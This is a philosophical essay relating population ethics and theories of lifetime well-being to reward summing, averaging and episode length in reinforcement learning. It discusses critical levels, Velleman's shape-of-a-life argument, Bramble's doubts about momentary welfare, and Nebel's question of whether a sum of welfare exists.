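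### A range of critical levels

Some philosophers and economists also leave populations of different sizes unranked, but only when their values are close. One way to do this is to use a range of critical levels and call one outcome better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With levels from 0 to 2, the running example gives these results.

| Further step | Reward | Value at level 0 | Value at level 2 | Effect on the episode |
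|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | better |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | unranked |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | worse |

The agent may stop after the second or third step, while Thornley's agent has no preference among the four stopping points. In ethics, the range expresses the intuition that adding a moderately happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) generalizes this idea. It uses a single critical level and requires one population's value to exceed another's by a threshold that depends on the difference in size. If the critical level is 1 and the threshold equals the difference in size, the ranking is the same as with the range from 0 to 2. Thornley's ranking is an extreme case, where the threshold is zero for equal lengths and too high to reach for unequal lengths.

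A range of critical levels can avoid the repugnant conclusion without endorsing its opposite. Suppose the range includes 0 and 2. With a critical level of 0, a very large number of lives at welfare 1 is better than one life at welfare 100, but with a critical level of 2 it is worse, so neither population is better overall. Blackorby and colleagues want a stronger condition, that some small, happy population is at least as good as every larger population at some low positive level of welfare. This requires the lowest critical level in the range to be above zero.

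### Objections to leaving options unranked

In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, Nebel (2015) argues that a difference in the number of people, even within some range, isn't enough to make populations incomparable. This objection is strongest against Thornley's ranking. His agent has no preference between an episode of two steps worth −1,000 and one of three steps worth 1,000, because they differ in length. With critical levels from 0 to 2, the longer episode is clearly better. Thornley can reply that his ranking is meant to make an agent safe and needn't describe what is good, but a designer would still want the agent to avoid a disastrous short episode.

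Rusonik and Gilboa propose an Archimedean axiom for populations. If one population is strictly better than another, adding enough copies of the better one to one side and equally many copies of the worse one to the other must eventually make the first side better, whatever each side contained at first. Thornley's ranking violates the corresponding condition for episodes. If the two sides start with different lengths, adding a million steps worth 10 to one and a million worth 0 to the other leaves them unranked. A range of critical levels ranks the side given the steps worth 10 higher once the added difference outweighs the initial one.

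Ranges of critical levels have a problem that John Broome calls greedy neutrality. With critical levels from 0 to 2, adding a step worth 1 makes an episode neither better nor worse, while losing 0.9 from an earlier step makes it worse. Together, the two changes raise the sum by 0.1, which is within the range, so the new episode is unranked against the old one, even though one would expect it to be worse. The extra step prevents a definite loss from making the episode worse, and for Thornley's agent, a change in length can do this for a loss of any size.

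Gaps in a ranking can also lead an agent to trade itself into a worse position. Suppose it holds a three-step episode worth 9. Someone offers two steps worth 8 instead, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference between them. If someone then offers three steps worth 8.5, it may accept again. It now has three steps worth 8.5, which it regards as worse than the three steps worth 9 it started with. This can happen to Thornley's agent and to one that uses critical levels from 0 to 2.

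A common reply is that the agent should refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the 8 and reject the 8.5, which prevents the loss. However, another agent that holds the same 8 but never had the 9 could accept the 8.5. Their choices differ only because of options that are no longer available, so the first agent avoids the loss by giving up memorylessness, the condition that ruled out the episode average.

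## Whether moments of welfare combine as rewards do

The designer of a reinforcement learning problem sets the reward for each step, along with its unit and zero point, but nobody can stipulate how well a person's life is going at a given moment. Anyone who treats a life as an episode therefore has to argue that people have a level of welfare at each moment, and that these levels determine the value of the whole life.

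### The shape of a life

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that moments of welfare combine as rewards do. He describes one life that improves from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement, and another that declines from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the first life better, even if both contain the same amount of momentary welfare. Suppose the improving life has welfare 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in successive periods and the declining one has 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Both have a sum of 15 and an average of 3, so the objection applies equally to summing and averaging. A discounted sum distinguishes the two lives, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it ranks the declining one higher, by 13.1 to 11.4.

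Velleman doubts that we are failing to imagine the case as described and assuming that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood. He adds that if moments simply added up, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, and someone a few chapters into a biography could note that its subject was already fifteen years ahead. He thinks nobody reads biographies that way. A defender of summing could answer that later misfortune can't take away fifteen good years.

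An engineer could easily make an agent prefer the improving life by setting the reward at each step to the welfare at that step plus half the change since the previous step. This reward depends on the past only through the previous level of welfare, so adding that level to the state restores the standard form. When the rewards are summed, the adjustments cancel like the potentials in reward shaping, leaving half the difference between the last level and the first. The improving life now scores 17 and the declining one 13.

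Some philosophers think that improvement is good in itself. *All's Well That Ends Well?* objects that making the beginning of a life worse also gives it an upward slope. It imagines someone near the end of a successful life who has forgotten the first half and pays an investigator to look into it. The investigator phones with the "good news" that it was horrible. Under the formula above, lowering welfare in the first period by 1 lowers the score by only ½ because the steeper rise makes up for the other ½, but it is hard to believe that a steeper rise makes up for any of the loss.

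The paper proposes instead that welfare at the end of a life counts for more than welfare at any other point. Weighting rewards this way could change when an agent stops. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and −1, counting the last reward before stopping twice gives scores of 10, 11, 10 and 7 for the four stopping points. A summing agent would then stop after the second step instead of the third, while an averaging agent would still stop after the first.

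Velleman would accept neither formula, because he thinks no calculation from levels of welfare can work, even one that takes their order into account. He compares a politician whose years of struggle end in election to high office with one whose same struggle is cut short by a lottery win and early retirement. The two lives could have equal welfare at every moment, but the election makes the struggle worthwhile, while the lottery win makes it unnecessary. An agent that remembered all its past rewards still couldn't use them to tell these lives apart.

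If the state records the full history, any numerical score for whole lives can be written as a sum of its step-by-step changes, as the episode average was. Another of Velleman's examples suggests why this doesn't answer him. Two people suffer the same misfortune, and later one learns a lesson from it while the other learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. Suppose the misfortune is worth −10 at the time and the learning is worth 3 in both cases. In Velleman's view, the lesson redeems the misfortune, so it no longer counts against that person's life. To get this result from a sum, the designer would have to give a reward of 13 for the lesson, which brings the total to 3. But the person who learns the lesson is no better off at that moment than the person with the encyclopedia, so the 13 doesn't measure how well off anyone is at any time.

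Enlarging the state therefore preserves the sum, but the rewards no longer correspond to momentary welfare. Although this doesn't matter for engineering, it is a serious loss for philosophy, because almost any view about the value of lives can then be written as a sum, including views on which a long dull life is never better than a short excellent one.

One could also revise the idea of momentary welfare. In *A New Well-Being Atomism*, Hersch and Weltman hold that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments. Their account of momentary well-being is meant to capture what earlier versions of this view missed. If the value of a moment can include its bearing on earlier moments, 13 may be the right number for the lesson after all. Velleman would object that we ordinarily think of present welfare as a fact about the present.

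He also argues that deciding when to die is more like deciding how to end a story than deciding when to cash in one's chips. A person may reasonably be willing to die with a few good weeks still ahead, but an agent that maximizes a sum never would be.

Velleman treats animals as a special case. He assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as lasting through time, and so can't care about one sequence of moments more than another. He concludes that its good moments don't add up to anything, not even zero. By the same reasoning, the oyster has no lifetime total that could exceed Haydn's, however long it lives. But it also seems to follow that a year of pain is no worse for a cow than a minute of pain, which is a serious drawback of solving the oyster problem this way.

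### Whether welfare at a moment exists

Velleman believes that people fare well or badly at particular moments. Bramble argues in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* that only whole lives go well or badly for people, and that there is no such thing as welfare during a moment, a day or a childhood. If he is right, nothing corresponds to the reward at a step, and we cannot sum or average welfare within a life.

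One of his arguments is that genuine well-being matters for its own sake, unlike the "well-being" of a newly serviced car, and that only lifetime well-being matters in this way. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds. He argues that if every second, every pair of seconds and every longer period mattered in addition to the life as a whole, people would have far more welfare than is plausible.

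This works against counting momentary welfare in addition to lifetime welfare, but summing doesn't do that. An agent's summed reward includes each step's reward only once. Bramble considers the reply that lifetime welfare is made up of momentary welfare, and answers that it might have been made up of something else, in which case moments needn't have mattered. That answer seems weak, because moments still matter if lifetime welfare is in fact made up of them.

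His other, stronger argument concerns what could make a single moment good for someone. An instant with no duration is too short for any experience. If a moment is the shortest time in which someone can feel pleasure, it leaves out most of what we care about. Bramble imagines Mary, who has a family and a flourishing career, but whose only feeling at 3.45 one afternoon is intense enjoyment of an espresso. Other theories of welfare also count achievement and knowledge, but Bramble argues that a world that existed for only one moment would contain neither, because both require a past. If welfare at a moment depends only on what exists at that moment, these goods can't contribute to it.

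It is also hard to add up moments without missing some pleasures or counting them more than once. Suppose the shortest possible pleasure lasts one second and a life lasts sixty seconds. If we divide the life into sixty separate seconds, we miss any one-second pleasure that begins halfway through one of them. If we instead let a one-second moment begin at any point, a pleasure slightly longer than a second fills infinitely many overlapping moments, so we count it infinitely many times.

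Engineers who divide continuous time into steps can avoid this problem by treating reward as a rate. If a pleasure has intensity 4 for one second and a cut falls halfway through, each side gets 2, and the total is 4 wherever the cut falls. Bramble doubts that a fragment of a kiss is a pleasure, or that such fragments add up to the value of the kiss. But his doubt is Velleman's challenge on a smaller scale, so the problem of where to cut adds little to that challenge.

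Averaging has one small advantage over summing when the levels are rates. If we halve the length of every step and keep the levels the same, the average doesn't change but the sum doubles. To avoid this, we have to multiply each level by the length of its step before summing.

Longer time-slices would also help, since a year is long enough to include achievements. Bramble rejects welfare over a year too, though his examples are less forceful against it than against welfare at an instant. If we keep lengthening the slices, each life becomes a single slice, and we can still add or average the lifetime welfare of different people, as Grill does. The closest counterpart in reinforcement learning is a task with a single reward at the end, such as one where a program marks only a language model's final answer.

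In an earlier paper, *Whole-Life Welfarism* (2014), Bramble uses lifetime welfare to explain why no number of people enjoying a lick of a lollipop could outweigh one premature death. Each extra lick adds nothing to anyone's life as a whole, so all of them together add nothing. The same idea might explain why Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. It is less convincing for headaches within one life. If an extra mild headache never made a life worse, we could add headaches one at a time until they filled the life without ever making it worse, but a life of constant headaches is surely worse than one without them.

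### Unconscious years and idle steps

Bramble still accepted momentary welfare in that paper, where he describes Rip, who is extremely well off as a child and as an adult but spends a very long time unconscious in between. He uses the case to reply to the philosopher Ben Bradley, who holds that the dead have a welfare of zero at every moment, much as an agent in a terminal state keeps receiving zero reward. Bradley reasons that a living person's welfare is zero whenever nothing is good or bad for them. Bramble objects that a long enough period of unconsciousness would then make Rip's average welfare extremely low, when most of us think it is very high. He concludes that Rip has no level of welfare in those years, just as a radio turned down to zero makes no sound.

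Suppose Rip has welfare 10 for 20 years, lies unconscious for 60, and then has welfare 10 for another 20. His total is 400 whether he has a welfare level of zero while unconscious or no level at all. His average is 4 if we count the unconscious years and 10 if we don't, so the case is a problem for averaging but not for summing. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the 60-year delay also reduces the weight of his last 20 years in a discounted sum by nearly half, whatever his level was during the gap.

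A defender of averaging can agree with Bramble and average only over conscious time. But then, if Rip's next year would have welfare 8, it would be better to keep him unconscious for that year, because the 8 would lower his average. This is a milder version of Early Death. Counting unconscious time as zero avoids this problem, but then a coma would improve a miserable life. Forty years at −5 average −5, and adding 60 unconscious years raises the average to −2, although the person suffers as much as before.

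Designers face the same choice when an agent has to wait. Suppose it receives 10, waits three steps for a door to open, and then receives 12. If the idle steps count toward the average, waiting lowers it from 10 to 4.4, so the agent should stop before the wait. If they don't count, waiting raises the average to 11. If the designer programs the wait as one long action that counts as a single step, the average is 7.33. An agent that maximizes summed reward waits in all three cases, because waiting raises its total from 10 to 22.

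We have good reason to count an agent's idle steps if it keeps restarting, because they delay its next episode. That reason doesn't apply to Rip, whose sleep takes no time away from anyone else's life.

### What a sum of welfare would be

Rip's total is the same either way because a welfare level of zero adds nothing. But this assumes that welfare has a true zero. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks what could give welfare such a zero and what it would mean to add one person's welfare to another's.

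Two objects at 2°C don't have a combined temperature of 4°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. If welfare is like Celsius temperature, we can compare people's levels and the sizes of their gains and losses, but we can't add the levels. We can still average them, since the average is the level at which the differences above and below cancel out. The challenge therefore applies more directly to summing than to averaging. We can't solve the problem by calling a natural-looking level zero unless we can show that people at that level have zero welfare.

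Length doesn't have this problem, because laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Nebel looks for an equally natural way to combine welfare and tests several candidates against the axioms that length satisfies. Those axioms include counterparts of the Union and Archimedean axioms for populations, so adding the same thing to each of two things never changes which is greater, and nothing is infinitely greater than anything else.

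| What we combine | What the sum of two people's welfare would be | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of a life | the value of one long life with a segment as good as each person's life | order can't matter, and enough dull segments beat any wonderful life |
| Lives side by side | what both lives contribute to the goodness of a population | presupposes the total view |
| Lives in sequence | the value to one person of living both lives in turn, without memory of the first | may be impossible, and makes repeating a good life better every time |
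| Basic goods | the value to one person of equally good things that don't interact | some goods may have no such substitutes |

The last proposal can accommodate the shape of a life by listing "your life goes downhill" as one more bad thing, much as the engineer's formula adjusts for falling welfare. But it requires that one person could have substitutes for any collection of goods in any number of lives. Nebel doesn't think any of these difficulties is decisive, and he leaves open whether the sum of welfare exists.

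This supports averaging less than it might seem to. Suppose welfare has no true zero, and a ranking of populations may use only the information in the welfare scale. Given some modest further assumptions, whether adding people makes things better or worse then depends on how their welfare compares with the existing average. Adding the slightly less tormented children in Parfit's Hell Three would therefore still make things better. Nebel finds this unacceptable and concludes that we must either find a true zero or let rankings use more information than the scale provides.

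Some economists rank outcomes by adding up numbers without claiming that the sum measures an amount of anything. Bowling and colleagues use rewards in the same way, since the rewards only have to reproduce a ranking of histories. Nebel grants that if we already had the right numbers and knew how to rank outcomes with them, it wouldn't matter in practice whether a sum of welfare existed. A designer can start from a ranking and choose rewards to fit it, but many philosophers want to use amounts of welfare to find out which outcomes are better.

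### The boundary between persons

Nebel's first proposal turns two people's lives into segments of one life. He takes the phrase "fused into one" from John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society like a single person. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

Suppose Ann has painful dental treatment, worth −5, and later gains 8 because she keeps her teeth. The gain compensates her for the pain. If Ann has the −5 and Bob has the 8, she gets nothing in return, but the sum is still 3 higher and the average 1.5 higher than if both were at zero. The objection therefore counts equally against summing and averaging across people, but it doesn't apply to either within one life.

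Hurka asks what difference between times and people could justify treating them differently. Compensation is a natural answer, but it doesn't support Grill's combination of summing within lives and averaging across them, because averaging doesn't compensate Ann either.

The shape of a life, by contrast, gives us a reason not to add up moments within a life, but this reason has less force between strangers, whose lives don't form a single story. Nebel sees no clear reason why adding welfare across people should depend on the highly controversial claim that it adds up over time within one person. Someone could accept either kind of addition and reject the other.

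A stream of rewards contains no boundary of this kind. A robot nurse that lowers one patient's welfare by 5 and then raises it by 8 receives a total reward of 3, and so does one that lowers one patient's welfare by 5 and raises another's by 8. To distinguish the two cases, the designer would have to record whose welfare each reward represents and then decide how much one patient may lose for another's gain.
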